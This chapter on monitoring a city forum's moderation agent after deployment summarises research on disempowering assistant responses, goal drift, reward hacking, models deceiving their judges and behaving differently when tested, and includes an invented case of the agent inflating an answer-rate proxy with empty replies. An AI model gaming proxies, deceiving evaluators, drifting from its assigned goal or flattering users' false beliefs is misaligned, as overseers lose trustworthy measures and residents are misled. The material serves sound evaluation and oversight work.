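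## Monitoring the agent after deployment

Even a trial with a clear result only describes the months in which it ran. Afterwards the supplier may install a new model, and the residents may find something new to quarrel about. Keeping the discussion inclusive is a maintenance goal, and the discussion can lapse at any time, so a finding that the forum is inclusive becomes weaker evidence with every week that passes. (In the language of runtime verification, the verdict is never better than "presumably true".)

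The city therefore has to keep collecting evidence for as long as the agent runs. It should plan this before deployment, because it can't go back and record evidence it missed.

### Six kinds of monitoring and some missing tools

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on this material to distinguish six categories of monitoring. The forum examples are invented.

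| Category | Main concern | Example for the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of hidden posts that employees restore |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How long a post waits for review |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether residents understand why the agent hid their post |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Posts that contain hidden instructions to the agent |
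| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | How long the city keeps residents' addresses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people in every district take part in public life |

A city could do well on most of these categories and still know little about whether it is meeting its goal. Software already measures waiting times and failures, but inclusiveness falls mostly under human factors and large-scale impacts, where the methods are least developed. Rao and colleagues list the lack of metrics for benefits to people as one of the gaps, and workshop participants were still asking how to define impact. Incident reports don't fill the gap, because they miss harms that are too small to notice in any one person's case, such as 300 residents each posting a little less often.

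Practitioners also lack baselines and thresholds. They can tell whether a system has got worse only if someone measured how it performed before, and they need to have decided how large a change calls for action. The city has last year's figures for three indicators, but if it had never measured the hostile share under human moderators, it could not tell whether 8 per cent was worse than before.

Another problem is that in deployment, ground truth (the correct answers used to check the system) is often late, expensive or unavailable. Nobody knows whether an exchange was hostile until a person has read it, and the city has to wait 60 days to see whether a resident has stopped posting.

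Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views but tested no methods, so their report is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what works. Their literature review also ended in June 2025.

### Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, attempted what practitioners at the workshops found so difficult. They tried to measure a social value in a product that people were using, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude. They wanted to know whether conversations with it make people less able to run their own lives. "Empowerment" has many meanings, so they chose a narrow one. They call a person situationally disempowered, to a greater or lesser degree, if that person

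1. has a false picture of the world,
2. makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or
3. acts in ways that don't fit those values.

In one example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, by pressuring her to put economic needs above nature when she would not have done so herself, or by drafting a public comment for her that misstates her position. A driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense, because losing a skill does not count if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

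A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a doubtful belief or a user asks it to make her moral decisions. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The patient depends on the doctor for information and prescriptions, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses that power.

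The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic has mild potential to distort the user's view of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot has severe potential. Opus also rated four circumstances that might increase the risk, such as the user's vulnerability. Models then grouped and summarised the flagged conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

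Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three kinds at that level, occurred in 0.076 per cent of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who had sent a message written by Claude and then regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These rates are probably too low, because users may never tell the assistant that they regret a message, and they do not know when a belief they have adopted is false.

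### How far to trust the rates

Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with one person's for 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. They report in the main text that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's, and in an appendix that 74.3 per cent matched exactly. Being within one level is a loose test because each scale has only four levels. A model that rated everything "mild" would pass except where the person chose "severe", and random guesses would pass 62.5 per cent of the time if all four levels were equally common.

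Fifty conversations are also too few to confirm such a small rate. The 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of those the larger model rated. If that model wrongly rated one in 200 as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare.

Other errors make the rates too low. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 11.7 per cent of those the larger model classified as moderate or severe. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates. The conclusion that severe cases are rare but do occur, and are more common in personal conversations, is therefore safer than the exact figure.

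The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before June, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump.

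People talking to Claude more about personal matters could explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Vulnerable users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, or more of them may have begun to leave ratings. Better models could also have raised the rates without any change in these conversations, because if fewer people left ratings to complain about basic errors, these conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

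Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average, for all three kinds. Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had come to believe something false, but well below average when users had acted on advice and regretted it. A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, approval is clearly a poor warning signal for harm that people don't notice. For example, a resident might warmly thank the forum agent for agreeing with him in private that his neighbours are plotting against him.

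The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. When they used it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts that invited disempowering responses, the rate of such responses hardly changed.

Two of the four authors list Anthropic as their employer, and Anthropic's own models did the scoring. Some evidence suggests that model judges favour answers from models in their own family, which would make the scores too lenient. But few outsiders could have obtained such data, and the paper reports findings unflattering to the company. Outsiders can't check the original conversations, but the researchers published their prompts, so other companies can repeat the analysis on their own assistants.

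### What to record

The city can log more than Anthropic could study, because it can follow a resident's posts over many months instead of only within one conversation. For each post, the log should contain what the agent saw, what it did, when it acted and whether an employee reversed the decision. The log also has to include the posts the agent left alone, because otherwise nobody can later find the insults it overlooked.

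The log should also record the agent's version, including its model, instructions, tools and memory contents. If the supplier replaces the model and the city doesn't record it, a later change in the agent's behaviour will be hard to explain. The log also needs the version of any model that scores the exchanges. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for reviewing long records of agents, recommends keeping the original transcripts, the scoring model's settings and its verdicts. Others can then examine those verdicts later, whereas running the scoring model again may produce different ones.

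Long records are hard to read even when they are complete. Pilditch and colleagues analysed a research task in which an agent had to write a scientific paper, another goal without a clear test of success. The agent started helper agents 79 times, and the system produced 13 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The software extracts recorded events, asks language models to label what the agent was doing at each stage, and links each label to the relevant part of the transcript. The labels suggested that the agents had spent much effort on operational work and on writing the manuscript but showed little sign of a sustained search for hypotheses, which a final score would not have revealed. Repeated or matching verdicts from models make the labels more reliable, but they can still be wrong, so a person has to follow some of the links and check the transcript.

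Workshop participants worried that monitoring could itself invade privacy. Even a log without names may identify someone through its times and details. The city could delete most private messages after a few months but keep a small random sample for longer, with access limited to the reviewers, so that it can still answer questions next year about what happened this year.

### How to sample and how often

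The city's quarterly audit of 400 exchanges is enough for a quarterly report, but a decline that began the day after one audit could continue for three months before the next. If trained readers instead labeled 400 random exchanges every week, at one minute each, the work would take nearly seven hours a week.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how common something is, but it is a bad way to find rare events. If three of the week's 1,500 posts contain threats, a random sample of 400 has a 39 per cent chance of including none of them. The city should also search all posts for possible threats, using software that flags too much rather than too little, and have a person read what it finds. These flagged posts must stay out of the estimate of the hostile share, because they were selected for looking bad and would inflate it. The readers should also check a few posts that the software did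 not flag, to see what it misses.

Small groups need extra attention too. A district that writes 40 of the 1,500 weekly posts would contribute only about 11 to a random sample of 400. The city can take more from that district and then correct for it. If district $h$ produces a share $W_h$ of all exchanges, and the readers find a hostile share $\bar{y}_h$ in its sample, the estimate for the whole forum is

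$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_h W_h\, \bar{y}_h.$$

None of this reaches people who have stopped posting. A pop-up survey won't work either. A workshop participant warned that most people ignore such surveys and only the unhappy respond. Each quarter, the city could write to a random sample of registered residents, including inactive ones, and call some of those who don't reply. It should choose different people each time so that nobody has to answer constantly.

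How often to check something depends on how quickly it can change and how much damage a delay would do. The city should look for threats every day, audit the hostile share every week, and survey former users every quarter. It should also run extra checks in response to certain events, such as a new model or an approaching election. A city has no reason to choose between scheduled and event-driven monitoring, a question the workshops left open.

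Someone with the power to act on the results also has to read them. The two employees know the forum best, but they may have grown used to the agent or may not want their old workload back. The supplier wants to keep its contract. A reviewer from another department or a residents' group could label part of the weekly sample without seeing the others' labels. The council should agree in advance how to respond to problems, because workshop participants described cases in which monitoring had found a problem and it was unclear what to do next.

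| Trigger (invented) | Who acts | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A threat against a resident | Employee on duty, the same day | Hide the post, contact the resident, find out why the agent missed it |
| Employees restore more than 10 per cent of a week's hidden posts | Both employees | Let the agent suggest posts to hide, but not hide them itself |
| The hostile share rises and stays high | Outside reviewer, within two weeks | Look for the cause |
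| New model, instructions or tools | Employees and supplier | Test the new version before it goes live |
| A district stays below the council's minimum for a quarter | Council | Decide whether to change the agent's methods or its own outreach |

### Adding up small increases

It is easy to recognise a threat, but harder to decide when a hostile share has risen. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the standard error for 400 independent exchanges is

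$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. A common rule is to react only when a week is more than three standard errors above normal, which here means above about 8.3 per cent. The rule looks at each week separately, so it can miss a smaller increase that lasts.

A cumulative-sum chart keeps track of the earlier weeks. Engineers have used such charts since the 1950s to notice small, lasting faults in production. If $x_t$ is the hostile share in week $t$, $b$ the normal rate and $a$ an allowance for ordinary variation, the sum is

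$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - b - a).$$

Each week, the city takes the rate found in its audits, subtracts the normal rate and an allowance, and adds the result to a running sum. A good week gives a negative result, which lowers the sum. The sum cannot go below zero, so a good spring can't hide a bad summer. In this example, which uses invented audits, the city sets the normal rate at 5 per cent, the allowance at 1.5 points and the alarm at 4.5 points.

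| Week | Hostile exchanges out of 400 | Hostile share | Share minus 6.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 7% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 32 | 8% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 32 | 8% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 8% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The alarm sounds in week five, although no single week exceeds 8.3 per cent. One week at 8 per cent could be bad luck, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation for three in a row after a week at 7 per cent.

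Fixed limits work only if the normal rate stays the same. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes comparing each new value with a moving average that gives recent values more weight. The full method also looks for unusual combinations of measures. In simulations of an agent drifting from its goal, it detected the drift in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits, and gave fewer false alarms. The evidence is limited because Shukla worked alone and used mostly simulated data.

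A moving average also adapts to slow decline. With Shukla's default weight of 0.25 and a starting value of 5 per cent, the forum's average would climb to almost 7 per cent by week five. The gap between the hostile share and the average would grow to 1.9 points in week three and then shrink to 1.1, even though the forum was no less hostile. The method works well for detecting sudden faults in a system whose normal level changes for harmless reasons. The city wants to know whether its forum is worse than it used to be, so it needs a fixed reference point.

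### False alarms and repeated looks

The city's alarm settings need to be cautious because exchanges from the same quarrel are not independent. If every exchange were independent and the true rate stayed at 5 per cent, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm less than once in several centuries, and the three-standard-error rule about once in nine years. If dependence between exchanges made the weekly rate vary twice as much, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm roughly every year and a half, and the three-standard-error rule every 15 weeks.

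A wrong baseline does more damage. Suppose the forum's true rate has always been 7 per cent, but the city believes it is 5. The sum then grows by an average of half a point a week, and the alarm sounds after about nine weeks even though the rate hasn't changed. One audit of 400 exchanges can't rule this out, since its 95 per cent interval ran from 3.3 to 7.7 per cent. Three months of weekly audits would narrow the uncertainty to about 0.6 points in either direction, or somewhat more if hostile exchanges cluster. Shukla similarly recommends setting the alarm's sensitivity during a quiet period of normal operation. The city should check that the period was normal, because a baseline from an unusually hostile quarter would be too high and would delay the alarm.

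A higher alarm limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. With the city's settings, a lasting rise to 8 per cent takes between three and four weeks to detect on average. The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer just spends a day looking for the cause, the city can accept a false alarm every year or two. It would need much stronger evidence if an alarm automatically switched the agent off.

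Testing the data often also makes false alarms more likely. When nothing has changed, a test at the usual 5 per cent level still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If the city ran such a test on each week's fresh data for a year, it would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Watching many charts has the same effect. If the city tracked five measures in each of 20 districts, and each chart had a 0.2 per cent risk of a false alarm each week, there would be at least one false alarm in almost one week out of five.

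The city can reduce this risk by choosing a few charts that can trigger action and using the rest only to look for explanations. An employee who scans a hundred charts will nearly always find one that has crossed its alarm limit, and a supplier can just as easily find one that has improved. The city should also set the baseline, allowance and alarm limit before it sees the data, as with the standard for its quarterly verdict.

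### Finding out what has changed

An alarm means the numbers have probably changed. The cause may be drift in the agent, its surroundings or the measurement instrument, and there is a separate check for each.

To test the agent, the city can keep 100 old posts with their threads and give them to a separate copy of the agent each month. Because the posts don't change, a clear difference in its decisions must come from the agent. Language models vary from run to run, so the city should first repeat the test several times with one version to learn how much variation is normal. Real posts are better than invented ones because some models appear to recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

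The judges can be tested without the agent by having them score old exchanges again. The city already mixes 50 of these into its human readers' work each year, and it should also have a model judge rescore stored exchanges whenever the judge's version changes. Suppose the old version flagged 12 out of 200 stored exchanges as hostile and the new one flags 18. The hostile share would rise from 6 to 9 per cent even though the conversations were the same. The city would then have to rescore earlier weeks with the new version before comparing them with the present. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same model and prompts to the whole year of feedback.

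The surroundings can be checked by comparing like with like. Suppose that 3 per cent of exchanges are hostile in everyday threads and 13 per cent in threads about school closures. In spring, school threads make up 20 per cent of the forum, so the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 13\% = 5\%.$$

In autumn, when the council announces more closures, they make up half, and the rate becomes

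$$0.5 \times 3\% + 0.5 \times 13\% = 8\%.$$

The hostile share has risen from 5 to 8 per cent, enough to set off the alarm, but neither kind of thread has become more hostile. If the city reweights the autumn threads to match the spring mix of subjects, the rate is still 5 per cent. Like the within-topic comparison in the study of Claude, this reweighting shows whether a change in the mix can account for the increase.

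This kind of correction can hide harm that the agent caused. If the agent handles newcomers so badly that they leave, it has changed the forum's mix of people, and adjusting for that change removes part of the harm the city is trying to measure. Even when the council's decisions are entirely to blame, the adjusted rate of 5 per cent measures the agent's conduct, while residents still experience a forum where 8 per cent of exchanges are hostile. The alarm was right, and the city has to respond, perhaps by adding human moderators to the school threads.

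### Experiments on goal drift

An agent can gradually depart from its instructions after reading many messages, even if the underlying model stays the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* by making language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, two goals that required different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors, but none that directly told it to change.

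They measured drift by comparison with a run in which nobody put pressure on the agent. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests according to its goal in that run, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure, the score is

$$\max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. All four models drifted, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more insistent prompt, telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only one, reduced the drift significantly in every case.

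*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, these showed practically no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and could see the record of that model's decisions. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own now continued in the wrong direction. In this test, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

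Some models recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it. In a longer version of the test, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. An evaluator who looked only at their statements, or only at their new purchases, would have missed this. Similarly, the forum agent could apply a new rule to new posts but never restore the old posts it had hidden by mistake.

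The two studies also treat recovery differently. Arike and colleagues add up investments over the whole period, so an early lapse continues to affect the score. Menon and colleagues score what the agent holds at each step, so the score can return to zero once the agent has corrected itself. Evaluators need both kinds of score for a maintenance goal.

The city can't predict from either experiment how often its own agent will drift. A computer can calculate how much money is in the wrong stocks, but there is no formula for inclusiveness. The experiments also used only 10 or 20 runs per setting, and the results varied with the task and the wording. For example, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after the researchers stated more explicitly that it must use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. Apparent drift may therefore be an agent's interpretation of an unclear instruction,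 and "keep the discussion inclusive" is far less clear than an instruction about a budget.

The finding about inherited drift is a reason for the city to be careful when it replaces the model. The new model may perform well on the 100 stored posts with an empty memory, then copy its predecessor's habits once it reads the old notes and decisions. The city should test the new model both with and without those records before the change. If the results differ, it can start the new model without the old notes, or have an employee remove the ones that record bad decisions.

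## Detecting when an agent improves the proxy but not the goal

The city's alarms react when an indicator gets worse, but an indicator that improves can also be a warning. Imagine that the forum agent can see the weekly answer rate in its reports and starts answering first posts itself, with short replies such as "Welcome! Great question." The city's definition counts only answers from other residents, but the software behind the weekly report counts any reply. Within six months the reported answer rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Over the same period the share of newcomers who post again within a month falls from 38 to 36 per cent. (These figures, like all the forum's figures below, are invented.)

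The agent has improved a proxy for inclusiveness without making the discussion more inclusive. Researchers call this reward hacking when an agent learns it in training. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, and it may never have been told that the answer rate matters. A supplier can get the same result by trying many versions of the agent and keeping the one with the highest answer rate.

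### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the claim that a measure stops measuring well once somebody aims at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

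The regressional mechanism is at work whenever a proxy contains random error. Suppose the city wants its private messages to be friendlier, has residents rate twenty drafts, and keeps the one with the highest rating. That draft is probably friendly, but it probably also had lucky ratings. If $G$ is the true friendliness, $M$ the rating and $\varepsilon$ an independent error that averages zero, and both $G$ and $\varepsilon$ follow a normal distribution, then

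$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + (m - \mathbb{E}[G])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If friendliness and rating error vary equally, a draft rated 10 points above average is likely to be only 5 points friendlier than average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but drafts with higher ratings are still friendlier on average.

In the extremal mechanism, someone pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. When human moderators hid only a few per cent of posts, a smaller hostile share may have gone along with a more inclusive discussion. An agent that hid 40 per cent of posts could bring that share close to zero but would silence most criticism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such failures are hard to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once optimization leaves the familiar range.

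The causal mechanism arises when someone acts on a proxy that doesn't itself bring about the goal. Families with bank accounts may be poor less often, mainly because a steady wage leads to both an account and a better life. An agent told to reduce poverty could open thousands of accounts without raising anyone's wage. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone sets the measure directly, such as a teacher changing grades. The forum agent does something similar when it writes the replies that the software counts.

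In the adversarial mechanism, another party with its own goals exploits the proxy. If a city wants a friendlier telephone service and pays a contractor according to satisfaction ratings, the contractor may send the survey only to callers who sounded pleased. The forum agent's supplier would have a similar motive to inflate the answer rate if its fee depended on it.

These mechanisms often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes "adversarial" as too broad and questions whether the original law covered the regressional kind. The regressional kind also differs in practice for an evaluator, because it makes gains smaller than the proxy suggests, while the other three can make performance on the goal worse than before.

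### How the true score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model gets better at satisfying a proxy. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. Checking the results with people at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on these comparisons to serve as the proxies.

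The researchers then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model changes its behaviour in response to the scores. In best-of-$n$ sampling, it writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects one. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. The gain in gold score then followed

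$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-$n$, the gain is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

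Purely regressional error of the kind in the friendliness equation can't make the gold score fall, so the researchers attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. They found that larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. They also warned that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and that a gold model's scores may not match what people want.

Later researchers have filled in some of these gaps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and the language model may move a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

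$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula fitted experimental results well, but the experiments used a much larger gold model as a substitute for people.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on scores from two kinds of judge. When the judges scored answers immediately, the gold judge's score eventually fell, as in the 2022 experiments. When the judges reasoned first, the gold judge's score stayed high, but the trained models had learned adversarial strategies that deceived it. One small model won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger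 model, by deceiving a different judge. Agreement between two model judges may therefore mean that both were deceived.

### Experiments with rubrics

A detailed rubric may not be harder to exploit than a single score. Developers now use rubrics to train models on medical advice and other tasks without a simple test of success. They usually score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria that a model judge considers met.

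Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. To find the judge's errors, they had three stronger models check criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. With a weak judge in medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

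Even a judge that applies the rubric well can't make up for what the rubric omits. When the three models used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers improved in completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but dropped in factual correctness by 0.85 and in conciseness by 2.91.

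The rubrics help explain this, because about 90 per cent of their weight was on criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The share of these that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent. For criteria about correctness or things to avoid, it slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. A list of things to mention is easy to write, whereas nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. (Mahmoud and colleagues note that He and colleagues had already seen models write long self-evaluations to fool rubric judges in 2025.)

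*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger loss in medical advice and traced much of it to adding up points across criteria. A trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in text. It could make up the lost points with easy advice that nobody had asked for. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered about a third of the loss. Similarly, the forum's separate floors prevent quick replies from compensating for a silent district.

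In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked about 240 steps into a 600-step run, while the training judge's score kept rising.

| Experiment in medicine | Measure close to the training target | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
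| Mahmoud and colleagues | With the rubric, judges prefer the trained model on 85.8% of prompts | Without it, they prefer the original on 78.4% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Rubric coverage rises from 26.6 to 32.1 | Score on held-out physicians' criteria falls from 54.1 to 26.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Training judge's score climbs to 72% | Stronger judge's score peaks at 31.2%, then averages 28.2% late in training |

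The trained models were small, and other models did nearly all the grading. Training on rubrics also doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges given no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every writing comparison, though they disagreed on the science comparisons. The medical results are still strong evidence that a rubric score can rise while quality falls, because the pattern appeared with different judges and rubrics.

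### What the failure looks like in the forum's data

The forum's return rate fell by 2 points. If each figure is based on 1,000 newcomers, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the fall could easily be chance. A better test compares the change in the return rate with the increase expected from the rise in the answer rate.

Before the agent began to reply, half of the newcomers who got an answer returned, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. This gives the original return rate:

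$$0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 38\%.$$

If the agent's answers had been as useful as the residents', a 90 per cent answer rate should have raised it to

$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 47\%.$$

The actual figure is 36 per cent, 11 points lower. This gap is more than four standard errors, even after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rates. The two proxies no longer move together.

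The city can then split the answer rate by who replied.

| Share of first posts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by another resident | 60% | 53% |
| Answered only by the agent | 0% | 37% |
| Unanswered | 40% | 10% |
| Newcomers who return within a month | 38% | 36% |

All of the improvement comes from the agent's replies, which are the easiest to produce. Residents answer fewer first posts than before, perhaps because a post with a reply looks dealt with. If we don't count the agent's replies as answers, the old return rates predict about 36 per cent, which matches the result. The agent's replies may therefore have had no direct benefit.

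The same split can reveal problems within a rubric score. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a score fell systematically while the total rose. A score can also become too easy to earn. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2 per cent of cases, so the rubric no longer separated better answers from worse ones in those cases.

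The proxies could also have diverged for another reason, such as a holiday that kept newcomers from returning or first posts that were harder to answer. The city can check for drift and compare similar posts, but the clearest test would be to turn off the agent's replies in randomly chosen district sections. If residents' answers and the return rate recover only in those sections, the replies are the likely cause.

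### Looking for loopholes beforehand

The city can check its scoring before the numbers diverge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a simple test of a rubric, in which the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9. These results show that the rubric would encourage answers that name items without analysing them, even if they leave out important advice. The city already tests its scoring by adding empty sentences to the agent's messages. It could also remove the useful sentence from some replies and see whether the scores fall.

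Finding a loophole doesn't mean that an agent will exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first by calculating, for each loophole, its

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model produces it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited a loophole, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that loophole in only six of those runs. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to exploitation, and one judge was exploited more often than a less accurate one.

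Suppose the forum agent writes an empty greeting in 10 per cent of its replies, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of these as helpful. The agent copies an irrelevant page from the city's website in another 1 per cent, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of those. Accepted greetings then make up 6 per cent of all replies, and accepted copies just under 1 per cent, so the city should deal with the greetings first, even though the judge accepts a higher share of the copied pages.

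Lyu and colleagues worked with mathematics problems and taught their models the tricks beforehand, so the method may work less well on a forum. It also predicts only the first loophole. In several runs another trick later became dominant, so the city would have to repeat the audit after fixing a loophole.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a held-out indicator, a measure that nobody uses to train, reward or choose the agent. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge this way, but it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they could use it only at intervals. A held-out indicator becomes a target if it is used to choose between versions of the agent, for example if the supplier submits ten versions and the city picks the one with the best return rate. The indicator should also be of a different kind from the target, because a second model judge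 may have the same weaknesses as the first. What newcomers do after receiving a reply is harder to fake than a judge's opinion of it.

A city that publishes its definition and thresholds before each period will find secrecy difficult. It can still withhold which exchanges and weeks it will audit, and publish the details afterwards.

Rotating audits make it harder for an agent to prepare for any particular check. Yang and colleagues' method ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion isn't always rewarded. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent. That score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method.

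Overlapping criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5 per cent of the time. Leaving them out together raises this to 50 per cent. The city could rotate the criteria this way for its weekly checks, but it needs the same full set for every quarterly verdict so that the quarters are comparable.

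Another option is to limit optimization. Yang and colleagues would have had the best medical model by stopping at about step 240, but they needed the stronger judge to know that. A common alternative is a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as its answers move away from the original model's. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a larger penalty restored the quality of medical advice only once the model had stopped learning. Such limits prevent damage, but they may also prevent some real improvement.

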